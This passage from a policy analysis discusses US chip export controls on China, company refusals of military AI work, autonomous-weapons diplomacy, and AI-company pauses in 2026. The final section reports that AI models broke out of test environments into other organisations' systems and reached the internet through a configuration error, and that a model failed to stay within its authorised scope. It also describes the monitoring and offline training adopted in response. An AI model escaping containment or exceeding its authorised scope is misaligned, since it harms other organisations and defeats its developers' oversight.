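American pressure also predated 2022. The Bureau put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2015 over suspected nuclear weapons work, and added more in 2019 and 2021. It also cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019. The Chinese government created its second chip fund after those two actions. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 therefore means comparing lighter controls with heavier ones, and the trend before that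 date already includes any response to the earlier restrictions.

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

China's third chip fund, registered in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, is 69% larger than the second, but most of that increase is in line with the funds' earlier growth. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the three were set up at five-year intervals. At the same growth rate, the third would have reached about 300 billion yuan. The American controls may explain some of the remaining 44 billion, or inflation and a larger economy may explain it. With only two earlier funds to compare, this estimate of the trend is rough.

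Market share figures can also mislead, because a share can rise without any growth in output. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by TrendForce, a market research firm, that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. Suppose Chinese makers sell 20 chips in China and foreign makers sell 80. If an embargo cuts foreign sales to 20, the Chinese share rises from 20% to 50%, although Chinese makers sell no more than before and the country gets 60 fewer chips. Chinese output has surely grown, but the share doesn't show by how much.

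China's strongest growth has been in older kinds of chip. CSIS says Chinese capacity for these grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half the world total. Most of those years came before the controls, which were aimed at newer chips.

Progress on advanced chips is harder to measure, and much of the evidence comes from people with reason to sound confident. In February 2025 Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about the supply of advanced chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* adds that he described a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards more than 70% self-sufficiency. The 2015 plan used the same percentage for a different set of goods. An article in American Affairs counts about 30 organisations working on advanced lithography, the printing of circuits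 with light.

Chinese AI models have kept improving, but their quality is weak evidence of how good Chinese chips are. DeepSeek, the company whose models alarmed American investors in January 2025, reported training one of them on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay just below the 2022 limits, and could legally sell it to China until the Bureau lowered the limits a year later. Buyers who expected tighter limits had a year to stock up, and could keep using the chips for years after the ban.

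Enforcement has also been weak. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. On that forecast, about two-fifths of the total would bypass the ban on direct sales.

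Even the licensed trade was hard to supervise. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that the New York Times visited the registered address of New Matrix, a company approved to buy H200s, and found an empty building. China's progress under such leaky controls is poor evidence of what tight controls would do.

### Have the controls changed China's goals?

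There is no sign that China's leaders have dropped or reduced their plans for military AI, and their plans for chips have grown. The chip programme therefore counts as expansion on the scale of outcomes. The military AI programme has certainly not been reversed, but outsiders know too little about it to say confidently whether it has slowed, stayed the same or expanded.

Washington had approved hundreds of thousands of H200 chips that Chinese companies wanted, but Beijing kept most of them out of the mainland. Beijing apparently cares more about building up its own chip suppliers than about getting the best AI as soon as possible, even if doing so sets its AI companies back somewhat in the meantime.

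That preference predates the controls, going back at least to 2014, but the controls may have persuaded Chinese companies that did not share it. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, argues that no company can build a billion-dollar business on a technology that the next change of rules may take away. This is plausible, because a manager in 2021 had little reason to choose a worse Chinese chip over a better American one, but by 2026 he had seen the H20 banned and allowed again within three months.

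### Slower progress and faster substitution

Economists have tried to estimate the effects of American controls by comparing Chinese companies the controls hit with similar companies they didn't. Most use some form of difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over the same period.

The clearest evidence of harm is in Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa's *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026), which covers 2012 to 2024. After the Bureau put companies on the Entity List, their revenue fell by 58%, their employment by 33% and their assets by 36%, relative to companies it had not listed. Most of these effects lasted. The listing did not significantly affect solvency, so the companies generally survived.

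These effects are large, but they may overstate the harm to China as a whole. Suppose a listed company and an unlisted Chinese rival each sell 100 units, and customers move 30 units of business from the first to the second. The listed company now sells 70 and the rival 130, a gap of 60, although their combined sales are still 200. Albertson and his colleagues acknowledge that they also cannot see whether listed companies set up new ones to carry on the work. The Bureau does not choose its targets at random. The three researchers work for MITRE, which runs research centres for the American government.

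Studies disagree on whether American restrictions reduce research and patenting at the companies they target. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) find in *Technological Decoupling?* that American sanctions reduced the number and quality of patents at targeted Chinese companies, mainly because these companies worked less with American inventors. Companies that already had many patents, or worked in fields close to the American frontier, suffered less. This is a problem for the controls, since the strongest companies matter most to the armed forces. Albertson and his colleagues summarise four other studies, which find that companies did more research or filed more patents after the United States listed them.

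*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) measures the flow of ideas between the two countries. In fields that American policy restricted, American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% compared with other fields. Chinese companies also filed less abroad, which the study attributes to the loss of the American market. But companies have little reason to patent inventions in countries where they can't sell them, so some of the fall may reflect reduced trade rather than a reduced flow of ideas.

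The best evidence that controls speed up substitution comes from an older American rule, from 2007, that restricted goods with military uses. A draft of the rule listed 77 categories of product, but officials removed 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the goods removed from the list.

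The rule cut the value of restricted goods that the affected companies imported from the United States by 89.5% from its earlier average, relative to the comparison group. Other countries did not fill the gap, since imports of these goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%. The companies then spent 49.1% more on research and development and filed 41.3% more patent applications. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods responded by more than quadrupling their applications for related patents.

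The comparison is clever because officials had considered restricting both groups of products, but they did not choose between them at random. They dropped goods that had less military value or that China could buy elsewhere, so the companies that imported those goods may have faced different prospects. The study adjusts for each company's earlier growth, research and patents, which reduces this problem. Research spending and patents also measure effort better than success. A company that loses a good American component and spends heavily to replace it may still end up with a worse product than it would have had.

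Export controls can speed up China's shift to domestic equipment while slowing its overall progress. Restricted companies lose access to the best equipment, but Chinese suppliers gain customers who previously bought from American firms. Critics of the controls tend to emphasize the new suppliers, and defenders the lost equipment.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 rule. That rule denied the same chips to every company in China at once, so there is no unaffected group of Chinese AI companies to use as a comparison. The older rule covered simpler goods at a time when China's chip industry was much weaker, and most companies on the Entity List do not train AI models. The 2022 controls have probably slowed China's advanced computing and sped up the growth of its domestic chipmakers, but nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect.

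One piece of evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese companies are still short of chips. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 of the older American chips, and the Bureau approved 75,000. Alibaba may have inflated its request because it expected a cut, but it is unlikely to have asked for so many if Chinese chips met its needs.

### What the armed forces have obtained

The best public evidence of military access comes from purchase records. For *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found that several institutions close to the defence industry were buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips from Chinese suppliers.

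Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the American blacklist since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two Nvidia H200 chips for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). Earlier in the year its cybersecurity school had rented two servers with eight H200s each to adapt and train AI models. The university had also rented eight A100s and eight A800s, which are older Nvidia chips. Beihang University, which does research for military aviation, bought four A800s.

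These purchases show that the controls do not keep American chips away from military researchers, but they do not show that the chips went into weapons. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s for the management school. Another of its institutes rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluids, which is useful for designing aircraft but need not involve AI. The records also rarely show where the chips came from. The A100 had been restricted for four years by then, so someone may have smuggled these chips in or bought them legally before 2022.

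Reuters described purchases and rentals totalling at least 58 chips at Northwestern Polytechnical, a tiny number compared with the nearly 880,000 that the Bureau approved for Chinese companies in about six months. Public records cover only part of military buying, and presumably the least secret part. Even so, the comparison suggests that military researchers' needs may be too small for the controls to block easily. Adapting an existing model for a drone or a command post takes far less computing than training a leading model from scratch, and a research group that needs a few dozen chips will probably find them. Military researchers can also download models that Chinese companies have trained and published.

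The controls could still hold back China's armed forces indirectly, by slowing the commercial companies whose models the military may depend on. They could also limit very large simulations, which no laboratory can run on a few dozen smuggled chips. Public evidence does not show how much of China's military AI depends on computing at that scale, or whether a shortage of chips has delayed any weapon.

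### The strongest cases on each side

Defenders of the controls can accept that some chips get through. The Cipher Brief quotes one who says that, even with smuggling, the controls "impose a large differential cost on China's AI development". The Reuters records give this some support. Northwestern Polytechnical paid about $61,500 for each H200, while estimates of the ordinary price are usually $30,000 to $40,000. Two chips from a reseller are a small sample, but a buyer who pays that premium on thousands of chips gets far fewer for the same money. A delay is also valuable to a government that believes the next few years will decide which country leads in AI.

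Defenders can add that the harm to the United States has been bearable so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. Booming demand for AI chips outside China may have hidden some of the damage.

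The critics' best argument is that restrictions erode American leverage. An embargo works only while the target needs the goods, and each year of restrictions gives Chinese suppliers more customers, money and experience. Once their chips are good enough, Washington will have nothing left to withhold, and American companies will have lost a market that paid for their research. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimates that a complete break with China would cost American companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year.

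Long's estimate concerns a hypothetical break that goes well beyond the present controls. The distribution of gains in the estimate also weakens the critics' case. Companies in mainland China would gain only about $9 billion, or 12% of what the Americans lost, while those in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain more. This is a first-year figure from a model, and Chinese companies might take much more later. But it suggests that rivals in allied countries are a more immediate threat to American chipmakers than Chinese companies are.

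The argument depends on how long China needs to catch up in making advanced chips, and on whether Washington will enforce its rules until then. Washington's enforcement record is not encouraging. In early 2026 the Bureau showed Nvidia the conditions it planned to attach to H200 sales, and Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, which sent back edits, according to a congressional summary in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is not clear whether the Bureau accepted any of the edits.

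The rule on rented computing will be a better test than anything so far. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended a pause on its own mineral controls, and it seems to be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Data centres that already rent out more than the threshold have 90 days from when the rule took effect to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so their deadline is about mid-February 2027. If Washington enforces that deadline, Chinese companies that rent heavily overseas will lose far more computing than those that own their chips, and economists could compare the two groups, which they could not do with the 2022 rule.

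## Limits on military AI announced by companies and governments

US chip controls stop American companies from selling to certain foreign militaries. Some American AI companies have also refused to sell certain services to their own country's armed forces. Such a refusal is self-restraint, but it affects the customer as export controls do, because the customer can't buy what it wants from that company. The Pentagon is not Google's rival in the usual sense, but its programme was already running when Google pulled out, and it could look for someone else to do the work.

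### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software to identify vehicles, buildings and people automatically, and Google supplied some of it. After Google's involvement became public in March 2018, more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter arguing that the company "should not be in the business of war". On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

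Six days later Google published AI principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Google's refusal was mild. The company finished the work it had agreed to do, which gave the Pentagon about nine months to find a replacement. Google was also only one of several contractors. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft also took part.

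Maven counts as expansion on the scale of outcomes. The Pentagon has not published a schedule that would show whether the project slowed. Engineers probably lost some time replacing Google's part, but the project's later history shows no sign of a delay. In February 2024 an American military official said Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That May Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors on one map and helps officers choose what to strike. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion, and the agency in charge of much of Maven counted more than 20,000 users. In March 2026 Reuters reported that the deputy defence secretary had ordered the system to become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

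The protest may have had more effect on the Pentagon's rules. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, on the advice of a board that had begun its study in the months after the Google letter. Defence officials had a reason to respond because they wanted Silicon Valley's engineers to work with them. But the principles were general and did not rule out any weapon.

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google's competitors probably influenced the decision too. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. Google's pledge was losing it business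 without depriving the Pentagon of anything. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, willingly supplied the military. Claude was already running on classified systems, and the American armed forces reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). But Anthropic's contract terms excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The Pentagon insisted on being able to use any technology it bought for any lawful purpose. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told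 his department in January to put wording to that effect into its AI contracts.

The two sides' emails show that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the wording "all lawful uses" because American law permits some domestic surveillance, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Agencies can, for example, buy records of people's movements from commercial data brokers. Amodei's public objection to autonomous weapons was more limited. He said current models were not reliable enough to run them, but allowed that such weapons might one day be necessary.

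Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement. If so, neither side planned the uses they were arguing about, and the main disagreement was over who would decide which uses to allow.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described much wider limits. In a television interview on 20 November, he said Anthropic did not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). This appears to conflict with how the armed forces were using Claude. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's older terms, since in 2024 the company's published policy still barred government customers from using Claude to design or use weapons. Accounts of the court rulings describe a dispute over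 the two narrower limits.

### What the government did in return

Although the Pentagon could have bought from another company, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply its technology. Days later he called the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government had previously used only for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

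| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Donald Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces the designation |
| March | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic under two separate laws |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks one designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules that designation unlawful |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
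| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | The government opposes the request |

Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. In an internal memo, the Pentagon had given the company's dealings with the press as a reason for raising its risk level. She also thought the government was inconsistent, because it had first tried to force Anthropic to supply Claude and then called the company a danger. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, officials were still discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work. But Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she did not say it had to accept Anthropic's terms.

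The appeals court applied a different law, on federal purchasing. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more that would stop the model from doing work the contract allowed.

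The evidence for that fear was thin, although a general would have reason to worry about software that might start refusing tasks in the middle of an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court relied partly on the company's theoretical ability to send updates, and on reported refusals by the model that Anthropic had later fixed.

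The second designation remains in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while other federal agencies may still buy it. The government argues that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court to rehear it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The administration has not been united on the blacklist, and in September the Pentagon had to reaffirm it after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

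### What the refusal changed

On the night of 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI had agreed shortly before to supply the same networks.

Moving the work to other suppliers took longer than signing the contracts. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* described Claude as deeply embedded in military systems and still in use for the bombing of Iran. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified AI workload had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Palantir had moved its Maven work months earlier. The Pentagon therefore needed about six and a half months to replace 90% of Claude's work.

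That is the time it took to switch models, and it overstates the delay to military work because Claude kept running until its replacements were ready. The Pentagon has not published what the change cost. Staff had to test the new models and adapt software to them, and the new models may have been worse at some tasks. But the military suffered little interruption, since it could use Claude throughout a war with Iran after blacklisting Claude's maker.

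OpenAI says its replacement contracts with the Pentagon also rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon appears to have blacklisted one company for its conditions and then accepted nearly the same conditions from another.

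The contract language that OpenAI released soon after its Pentagon deal allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it can narrow that limit without asking OpenAI. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon the final say and wanted limits that would hold even if the policy changed. OpenAI may have other safeguards outside this clause, such as control over how it deploys its models.

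Anthropic's refusal may have led OpenAI to ask for explicit limits and the Pentagon to grant them, since the dispute was front-page news by the time OpenAI signed, but no minutes of those negotiations are public. There is no sign that the refusal changed what the armed forces built. Nobody has identified a fully autonomous weapon that the Pentagon cancelled, postponed or redesigned because Claude was unavailable, and if Parnell was telling the truth, the Pentagon had no such weapon in development.

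Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has checked. The company could evidently bear the loss, since Adevărul reports that it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. A smaller company with mostly military customers might not have survived. Other suppliers will have noticed, so the punishment makes future refusals less likely even if the courts eventually overturn it.

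### When a refusal only changes the supplier

Most refusals fail because the customer can turn to another supplier, which economists call substitution. Suppose that five companies could do a job and that each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the customer still has a 67% chance of finding a supplier. With ten companies, that chance rises to 89%.

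Engineers at different companies read the same news and sign the same letters, so a joint refusal is more likely than in the calculation, which treats refusals as independent. But each company that leaves makes the contract financially more attractive to those that remain, which makes a joint refusal less likely. After Google left Maven, Palantir built a large business on it.

A supplier's refusal is much more likely to stop a programme if the customer cannot make the product or get it elsewhere in time. Libya depended on Abdul Qadeer Khan's network in this way. Pakistan lost its French reprocessing plant but found another route to the same goal, so even the only supplier of a technology may fail to stop a programme. The supplier must also be able to withhold the product. A government can seize goods or compel production, as Hegseth proposed, and both the Pentagon and Chinese military researchers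 can download AI models that their developers have published.

A company that quits in the middle of a project disrupts it more than one that declines to renew its contract, but it also breaches the contract and frightens its other customers. Google gave nine months' notice. Anthropic never tried to withdraw Claude from the Pentagon and asked only to keep two conditions. Neither company seriously tried to deny the military its technology, so these cases are weak evidence of what a sudden and complete withdrawal would do.

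A company can also refuse to take part for reasons that don't depend on whether its refusal stops the programme. Many of the Google employees did not want to help build such a system, even if others built it, and they succeeded in avoiding that for several years. Those who hoped to prevent the system altogether needed a rule binding every supplier, which only governments can make.

### The American directive and declaration

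The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and the Pentagon revised it on 25 January 2023 in Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

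The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It exempts some kinds from the senior review, including systems that defend ships and bases under human supervision, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It also lets the department decide what level of human judgment is appropriate. In August 2023, seven months after the revision, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Russia and China therefore had little reason to think that the United States was giving up a military advantage through the directive.

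The second announcement came on 16 February 2023, when the United States presented a political declaration on military AI at a conference in The Hague. States that endorse it promise to review the legality of their AI weapons, test them, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not binding. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

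No known Russian or Chinese decision to cancel or limit an autonomous weapon refers to either document. The relevant archives are closed, but neither government has given any other sign of holding back. Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East (The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026), and Russia has a strong incentive to keep improving its own.

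The best candidate for a rival matching an announced limit concerns nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official asked China and Russia to declare that only humans, never AI, would decide to use them, as the United States, Britain and France had already done. In November Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. Russia has not joined the statement. China's statement closely matched the earlier American one, so American diplomacy very probably contributed. The two presidents had also been looking for something to agree on at their last meeting, and rulers can easily promise to keep control of their own nuclear weapons. China is not known to have had a programme to hand the decision to a machine, so it probably had nothing to reverse.

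China's broader position on autonomous weapons predates both American announcements of 2023, so neither can have caused it. In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a 2022 paper it suggested banning only a narrow class, including weapons that nobody could stop once started.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

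Unlike one company's refusal or one country's policy, a treaty could reverse a rival's weapons programme, at least if the rival joined and obeyed it. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

In October, 163 states voted in a United Nations committee for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026)). But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

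The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes for a group that favours a treaty, describes how delegates weakened the text. By Thursday evening they had put its main provisions in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night the protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still called for negotiations on an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words as well, and by half past three they had been removed.

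The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the Turkish outlet Anews, a group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. The consensus rule still applies, so Russia and the United States can each block a binding text in 2028, as they could in 2026.

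Russia did the most to prevent a stronger result. It argues that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, as The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* reports. It also blocked the agenda on the first day and demanded limits on the role of the European Union and campaign groups. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

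The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog post summarising a Guardian report, the country prefers to let each state impose its own controls. Directive 3000.09, the obvious American example, restrains the United States only lightly, but it may have helped the country argue that a treaty is unnecessary.

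Accounts differ on how much the Americans are to blame. Løvold blames them along with Russia, while diplomats quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* said that Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith and the American delegates looked for a compromise. The two accounts may describe different stages. RBC-Ukraine had earlier reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours in September editing an expert text and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike. By the last night in November, the United States did not need to object because Russia was objecting so firmly.

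Several American allies that are developing such weapons were also reluctant. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany favoured a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, another summary of The Guardian's reporting. Yet Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among 50 states that had called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. The two governments may have supported negotiations while hoping for a weak agreement.

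China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one, and was not among the five states that voted against negotiations in October. The United States said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the conference. But China could support a protocol in Geneva without much risk of having to obey one, because Russia was certain to object. China's own proposals would also ban few weapons that anyone is likely to build.

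## Pauses announced by AI companies in 2026 and their competitors' response

Unlike states running weapons programmes, the rivals in this case are companies developing a capability. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work after their AI models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the whole industry to slow down. The two companies' competitors in America and China already had staff and money and were training models.

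Neither company asked anyone to give up AI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The pauses were therefore unlikely to produce a reversal and could at most have led to a matching pause or some slowing.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text described a system that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready in time. The policy made no exception for what competitors were doing.

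Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge and explained the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

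In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models. The post cites a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

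That last reason is the most persuasive. Promising to pause until an impossible condition is met means promising to stop permanently, and competitors would have had good reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep that promise.

Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy makes restraint depend on the competition. The company says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, for as long as it believes the lead is significant. It says it will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the company says it is preparing for. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not weaken any existing safeguards.

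The old policy may also have prompted competitors to write their own. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own influence, but the timing makes it plausible. A company also gives up much less by writing a framework than by stopping a training run.

### The pauses of July to September

Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The table is based on company statements and news reports.

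| Company | What it paused or withheld | Made public | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access | 18 August | In stages, some of them quickly |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | In outline by 30 July, in detail on 18 August | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 18 August | 28 August |
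| OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that did not meet new security rules | August | As each piece of work complied |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | 31 August | After several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, from 20 September | By 25 September | 1 October |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No date given |

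OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) is the main source for the August measures. OpenAI later said that the two-week pause "did not halt all research". Anthropic described its own pause in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The last row is based on a Wall Street Journal story, relayed by Reuters, which said that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that shelves a release can still train its next model.

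OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If so, the company made a real sacrifice. But it has not published how long the delays lasted, and it had its own reason to accept them, because it needed to stop its models from attacking other companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that giving up some performance for reliability was good business anyway.

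OpenAI's September pause was the broadest and one of the shortest. It began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed 11 days later. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access and lets them practise on stored web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

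OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause had been public for about six days when it ended. A competitor that had paused in solidarity and waited for OpenAI's announcement before resuming would have lost three weeks while OpenAI was already training again.

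### Amodei's essay

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the incident at OpenAI in July could have been catastrophic with more capable models.

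He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch the work but does not slow it down.

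Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as also saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He therefore asked Washington to tighten its chip controls and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. Osgood's GRIT was meant to reassure a rival, but China could easily read this combination of self-restraint and denial as a plan to keep it behind.

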